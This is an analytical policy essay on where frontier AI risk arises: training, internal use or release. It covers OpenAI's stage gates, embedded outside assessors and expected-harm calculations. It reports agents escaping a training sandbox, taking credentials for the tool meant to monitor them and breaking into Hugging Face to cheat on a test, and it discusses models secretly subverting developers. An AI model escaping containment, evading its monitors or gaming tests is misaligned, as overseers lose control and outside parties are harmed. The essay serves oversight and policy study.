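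OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what it was looking for, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new kind of incident. The 30-hour margin is still encouraging because it would leave time for even a slow human response.

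OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored model uses to produce its output, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, a developer that monitored every rollout could run about 17 per cent fewer of them (1 − 1/1.2) than a competitor that had the same budget and skipped monitoring. Developers therefore have a reason to want a common rule, and outsiders have a reason to ask what share of its work a company actually monitors.

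### How other developers compare

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies is a useful baseline, although it predates OpenAI's changes. The twelve companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four policies did not cover conditions for halting development, and three did not cover when or how often to test. METR's totals do not show which companies would review a model again before their own staff relied on it.

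Anthropic's earlier policy required something close to a safety case. The LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its requirement to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. High-risk cases went to the board and to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 centres on periodic risk reports.

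Some of Anthropic's checks, such as the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, resemble OpenAI's scheme in practice. But a periodic report can come long after staff start using a model, whereas a review between stages has to happen before anyone uses it. If Lathe's maker reports every quarter and gives staff a new model the day after a report, the next report could be three months away.

Google DeepMind's published rules, as the 2025 post quotes them, depend on a model's abilities. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan. This catches a model that suddenly improves in the middle of a stage, but not a weaker model that moves from a sandbox to the company's servers, because its abilities haven't changed. OpenAI's scheme is better at catching moves between stages than improvements within one, though its requirement to justify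 continuing an RL run covers part of that gap.

METR's list shows that Meta and xAI had each published a policy by the end of 2025, but not how either treats the move from research to internal use. California's SB 53 offers a way to find out, since large frontier developers must now publish how they review safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. If either company published nothing on this, it would have a gap in its policy and might also be breaking the law.

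No Chinese developer was among METR's twelve. That count covers only one kind of document, and a company may have internal rules that it doesn't publish, or may publish them in another form. The Alibaba-affiliated team described ROME's sandbox safeguards and their failure in a technical report. This gave outsiders more information about a training accident than many policies would, but a report on one model doesn't commit a developer to anything for the next.

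Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it produces common definitions of the three stages, comparisons like this one will become much easier. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies are not among the planners.

### A gate before the next model

OpenAI reviews a model as it moves from the laboratory to employees and then to customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would restrict a different step. A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one.

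If every generation of models depended on help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, however fast training became. The real limit would be looser, because a company could keep using an older model during the wait.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the wait but would change its terms so that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then find problems that the developer had missed, before the model influenced its successor. Under this rule, Anthropic's unreleased, internal-only model could not work on its successor at all.

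The proposal would reduce one risk but create another, because companies would have a strong incentive to release models quickly, including some they would otherwise have kept internal for longer. It also assumes that the model is safe enough for the public, which was not true of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Outside assessors

In all the reviews so far, a company judges its own work. On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements that followed in November, which cover four organisations, as a pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes OpenAI linking them to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

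| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
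| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are useful questions, and OpenAI will let assessors see material that outsiders rarely get. METR may get a second assignment, on monitoring, though the two sides had yet to agree on its scope. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. He points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This matters a great deal for a system of gates, because outsiders would want to know whether anyone has skipped a review or ignored a dissent.

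The terms differ in ways that affect how much weight each report will deserve. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve Transluce's staff. Transluce may ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The terms ban publishing results about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about internal use, the stage outsiders already see least. A longer second assessment should follow in early 2027.

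Apollo will publish two reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it looks bad. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

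Goodfire is formally the least independent. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's analysis could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak substitute for an audit.

Critics mainly object that these terms fall short of the pledge. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff dismissed by OpenAI, called the September pledge an overpromise that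 the company wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. A separate public dispute began in early December over whether the narrower access is enough for the narrower questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole scope of the assessment as part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had the company's largest RL run, its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side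 named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

Apollo's task suggests that examining one training run would not be enough. One of its four claims is that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use, and records of a training run can't settle that. Another is that training did not encourage subversion, which could be true of one run and false of the next. METR is also studying the largest RL run, so two of the four assessments could depend heavily on the same evidence. Nightingale expects Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, the list of what Apollo asked to see and did not get may be the most informative part of its report.

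## Whether most of the risk still comes with release

Reviewing models before anyone outside can use them takes time and money, and the effort is easier to justify if much of the risk arises that early. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the July break-in exposed a huge gap in AI policy. But someone can accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still believe that most of the risk comes with release. The incidents did limited damage, and they came from ordinary faults that engineers can repair. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, and large-scale harm takes many users. Developers also learn things from a careful release that they can't learn from laboratory tests.

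### How much damage the incidents did

A sceptical newsletter article, AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, goes through recent cases one at a time and finds little harm in each. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and changed a citation tool's settings, but confirmed that they had altered no public-facing content and compromised no systems. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents got into accounts on four outside services but only read data in two of them, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's briefing *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

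The only case on AI Central's list that put a person in physical danger involved a released product, and no limit on training runs would have prevented it. A 16-year-old with no outdoor climbing experience asked Claude for a way down a mountain near Vancouver, and Claude described a route that did not exist. Rescuers took three hours to get him from the bottom of a cliff.

Some sceptics doubted that the break-in deserved its publicity. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "primarily a public-relations story" and compared it with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects this view because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. Platformer's argument is more convincing, since few companies would choose to advertise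 such failures.

The damage was also larger than it first appeared. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to an opinion piece, The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. Wikimedia believes that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata service in May. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face case made major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data.

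Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how many similar incidents nobody has heard about. Any such incidents were probably mostly mild, because a crashed hospital network or an emptied bank account has victims who look for the cause. A theft of model weights, however, could go unnoticed.

The incidents so far have been mild, but that is weaker evidence about the worst case. If one incident in 1,000 were a disaster, a hundred incidents would include no disaster about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access to several clusters and used it to look for information about a test. With the same access and a task that rewarded something else, they could have done much more harm.

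The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offers a different reassurance in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He treats the attack as a kind of upper bound, because OpenAI had switched off guardrails that customers' versions would have. He also notes that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not invented a goal of its own. But the missing guardrails count against the view that most of the risk comes with release, because they make the version OpenAI runs before release more dangerous than the one customers get. Marcus still expects more incidents and wants the case to be a wake-up call.

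### Harms that need many users and harms that don't

Fraud is the strongest example for the argument from scale. Fraudsters need access to a model and each victim has to receive a message, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to use. The same is true of bad advice. A model in training can't cause either harm at scale unless it interacts with many people.

The recorded cases of deliberate misuse also come from released models. On 10 September, Anthropic published a report on outsiders who had repeatedly got past its safeguards. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) summarises what they attempted and often carried out, including cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance and weapons development. Employees could misuse a model before release, but there are far fewer of them and the company knows who they are.

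A major intrusion or theft of weights doesn't need many users, because its size depends on what one agent or thief gets hold of. Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted that an attacker needn't wait for companies to adopt AI. Dangerous uses can also arrive before useful ones because they don't have to be as reliable. Nageswaran (2026), in *Do humans know when to stop?*, relays an argument from the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch that an AI system that succeeds at half its hacking attempts is already dangerous, whereas one that replaces workers has to be right nearly every time.

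Suppose Lathe succeeds at any task half the time. An attacker who tries ten targets and needs only one success will get it 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), while an employer who needs ten correct results in a row will get them 0.1 per cent of the time. Few employers would adopt such a model, but it could do serious damage.

Defenders of the release-centred view can reply that failed attacks set off alarms, and that a public model gives millions of people the chance to try. Release therefore raises the risk of a major intrusion too. But fraud is almost impossible without release, whereas an intrusion can happen before or after it. In July, one happened before release, although no one had asked for it.

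### Whether ordinary faults can be repaired

Many sceptics regard the Hugging Face break-in as a familiar kind of security failure. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access, which the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls "just bad design" in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He points out that browser developers assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring. He says OpenAI did not make that assumption.

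Others reached similar conclusions. The security firm Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Three months later, Higgins (2026) concluded in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, said people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions.

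Much of this criticism is about responsibility. Words like "rogue" can hide decisions made by managers, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may build the company's defence. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objects to the word, but its headline reports that recent events have led more researchers to call for a slowdown. People can reject the language of rebellion and still think the danger is serious, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth does in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth criticises talk of AI "civilisations" but says the agents' behaviour shows that testing and sandboxing need massive improvement.

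Narayanan and Kapoor now take a middle position. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute described AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". In September 2026, they argued that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that companies should be liable for such incidents. But they also accept that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem, and they say their views on safety have changed.

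Proponents of AI as normal technology can still claim that risks arise from deployment, because they use "deployment" to cover more than release. According to a summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that many readers find this claim nearly tautological. With deployment defined that broadly, the claim gives no reason to put the main check at release.

The sceptics, who blame ordinary sandbox faults, also have good reason to want checks before release, because that is when such faults cause harm. Their diagnosis supports the release-centred view only if companies will repair the faults and the repairs will last.

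There is some reason to believe that most of the risk still comes with release. Training offline and cutting off escaped agents faster should both reduce the chance of another case like July's, and engineers have contained hostile code for decades. But a typical software fault has no effect until somebody runs into it, and a capable agent looks for faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the break-in as a sign of loss of control because the agents acquired resources they had no legitimate reason to use. The New Indian Express reports that the agents also got the login details for the tool meant to monitor them.

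The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) echoes the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly linked systems eventually produce, however carefully people run them. If a research cluster with thousands of agents is such a system, fixing each fault will make accidents rarer but won't eliminate them.

Companies also have to want to make the repairs. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times account of two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. In that case, the release schedule made testing before release less safe.

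### What gradual release can teach

Developers can't anticipate everything that customers will do, but a company can release Lathe to a small group, watch what goes wrong and then let more people in. Suppose it allows 20,000 tasks in the first stage, 1 million in the second and 100 million a month after that, and Lathe makes a serious mistake in one task in 100,000. The company will probably see no mistakes in the first stage, where the expected number is 0.2, but it should see about 10 in the second. If it then fixes the problem before full release, it avoids about 1,000 mistakes in the first month.

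This is a strong argument for releasing slowly, and internal use can't fully replace a slow release because a company's engineers don't behave like fraudsters or a teenager lost on a mountain. But slow release only helps with mistakes that are fairly common, that somebody notices and that the company can correct. OpenAI first tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on some users, who liked it, so the results supported a full release. A disaster that happens once in 10 million tasks would probably not appear until full release, and a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

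A developer may also limit a release for reasons that have little to do with learning about the model. Interruptrr's *When AI Escapes* explains that Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations because it feared malicious use. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, regardless of what Anthropic learned from its partners.

Even a successful gradual release provides little evidence about the risks of earlier stages. For example, customers' tasks can't show whether a training sandbox will contain a model. The argument supports releasing models carefully, but not the claim that most of the risk comes with release.

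### Adding up the stages

A safety standard cited by Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. To compare stages, we also need exposure, meaning how many chances there are for the harm to happen. The total is:

expected harm = Σₛ (exposureₛ × probabilityₛ × severityₛ)

The sum runs over the stages *s*, with a separate term for each kind of harm within a stage. The sceptics' arguments concern different parts of it. They argue that mild incidents suggest low severity before release, that repairs lower the probability, and that scale makes exposure much higher after release.

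Suppose Lathe's maker estimates these figures for ordinary accidents and misuse:

| Stage | Exposure (tasks) | Probability of harm per task | Average severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with live access | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $0.2 million |
| Internal use for six weeks | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $0.5 million |
| First year after release | 1.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $2,000 | $24 million |

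Release accounts for 97 per cent of the total risk, even though a typical accident before release does more harm. The developer should put most of its effort into reducing the risk from release.

If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent in a single training run breaks into a vital system, such as a payments network, and causes $100 billion in damage, that adds $100 million in expected harm. Release then accounts for only 19 per cent of the total. Halving the chance of the disaster would prevent $50 million in expected harm, while eliminating all the harm after release would prevent $24 million.

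Which of the two cases holds depends on the probability of the disaster before release. With these figures, the two sides balance when that probability is about 1 in 4,300. If the disaster would cost $1 billion instead, they balance at about 2.3 per cent.

The same disaster might also happen after release. If it were equally likely before and after, the two $100 million terms would cancel out and release would again account for slightly more than half the total. A critic therefore has to show that a disaster is more likely before release by at least the balancing figure. Weaker safeguards and deeper access before release suggest that it is, but the far greater number of users after release suggests the opposite.

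There have been too few frontier training runs to estimate this probability from past experience. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would take about 13,000 runs without a disaster to be fairly confident that the chance is below 1 in 4,300, and developers have done far fewer than that. People who disagree about whether most of the risk still comes with release are therefore often relying on different guesses about this probability.

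People who disagree about which stage contributes the most risk can still agree on some measures. A check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs, whichever stage contributes most. In the first example, a network test that halves the expected harm during training saves $100,000 and might take an engineer a day.

### Side effects of a stricter gate

Stricter testing requirements for release could prolong internal use. Suppose regulators require 12 more weeks of testing for Lathe while its developer's staff keep using it. At $0.5 million for every six weeks, the wait adds $1 million in expected harm, so the extra tests are worthwhile if they prevent more than about 4 per cent of the $24 million in expected harm after release. But if every six weeks of internal use also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the wait adds $21 million, and the tests would have to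 prevent nearly 90 per cent of the harm after release. Regulators could avoid this trade-off by also restricting internal use during the wait.

Delay could also hurt people who defend computer systems. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, these limits got in the way when Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack, and the company turned to a Chinese model. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without such limits.

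Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced cyber abilities. Otherwise, he expects defenders to turn to Chinese models (Schneier, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*). But opening cyber-capable models to everyone would also help attackers, who Platformer thinks might gain more than defenders.

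Giving trusted defenders early access is a better compromise, and OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the attack. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that well-run evaluations before release can give defenders more time to prepare. This depends on defenders getting the model, or at least its findings, in that time. The essay also describes controls that rely on a single chokepoint as brittle, which is a reason not to trust any one control too much, including one at release.

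A release gate can also weaken without any change to the written rules. The UK AI Security Institute's testing periods before release have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days, according to The New Indian Express. That would be too short for many of the thorough assessments described earlier, let alone for observing how an agent behaves over several days of work.

Stricter training rules could shift risk from training to released products that learn from customers. Suppose a law bans live access during training but treats updates to a released product as ordinary maintenance. Lathe's maker could not run the 2 million live attempts it wants during training, but it could collect that many from customers in about 14 hours at 100 million tasks a month. Mistakes would then affect customers' own files and accounts.

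There is no clear sign that any company has trained on customer interactions to escape a rule. Cursor began doing so to improve its product, before most of the rules existed. But the method is now available to any company that finds training in a laboratory too restricted. A law could remove the incentive to switch by treating any change to the weights based on a model's live actions as training, whether the model is in a laboratory or a customer's code editor.
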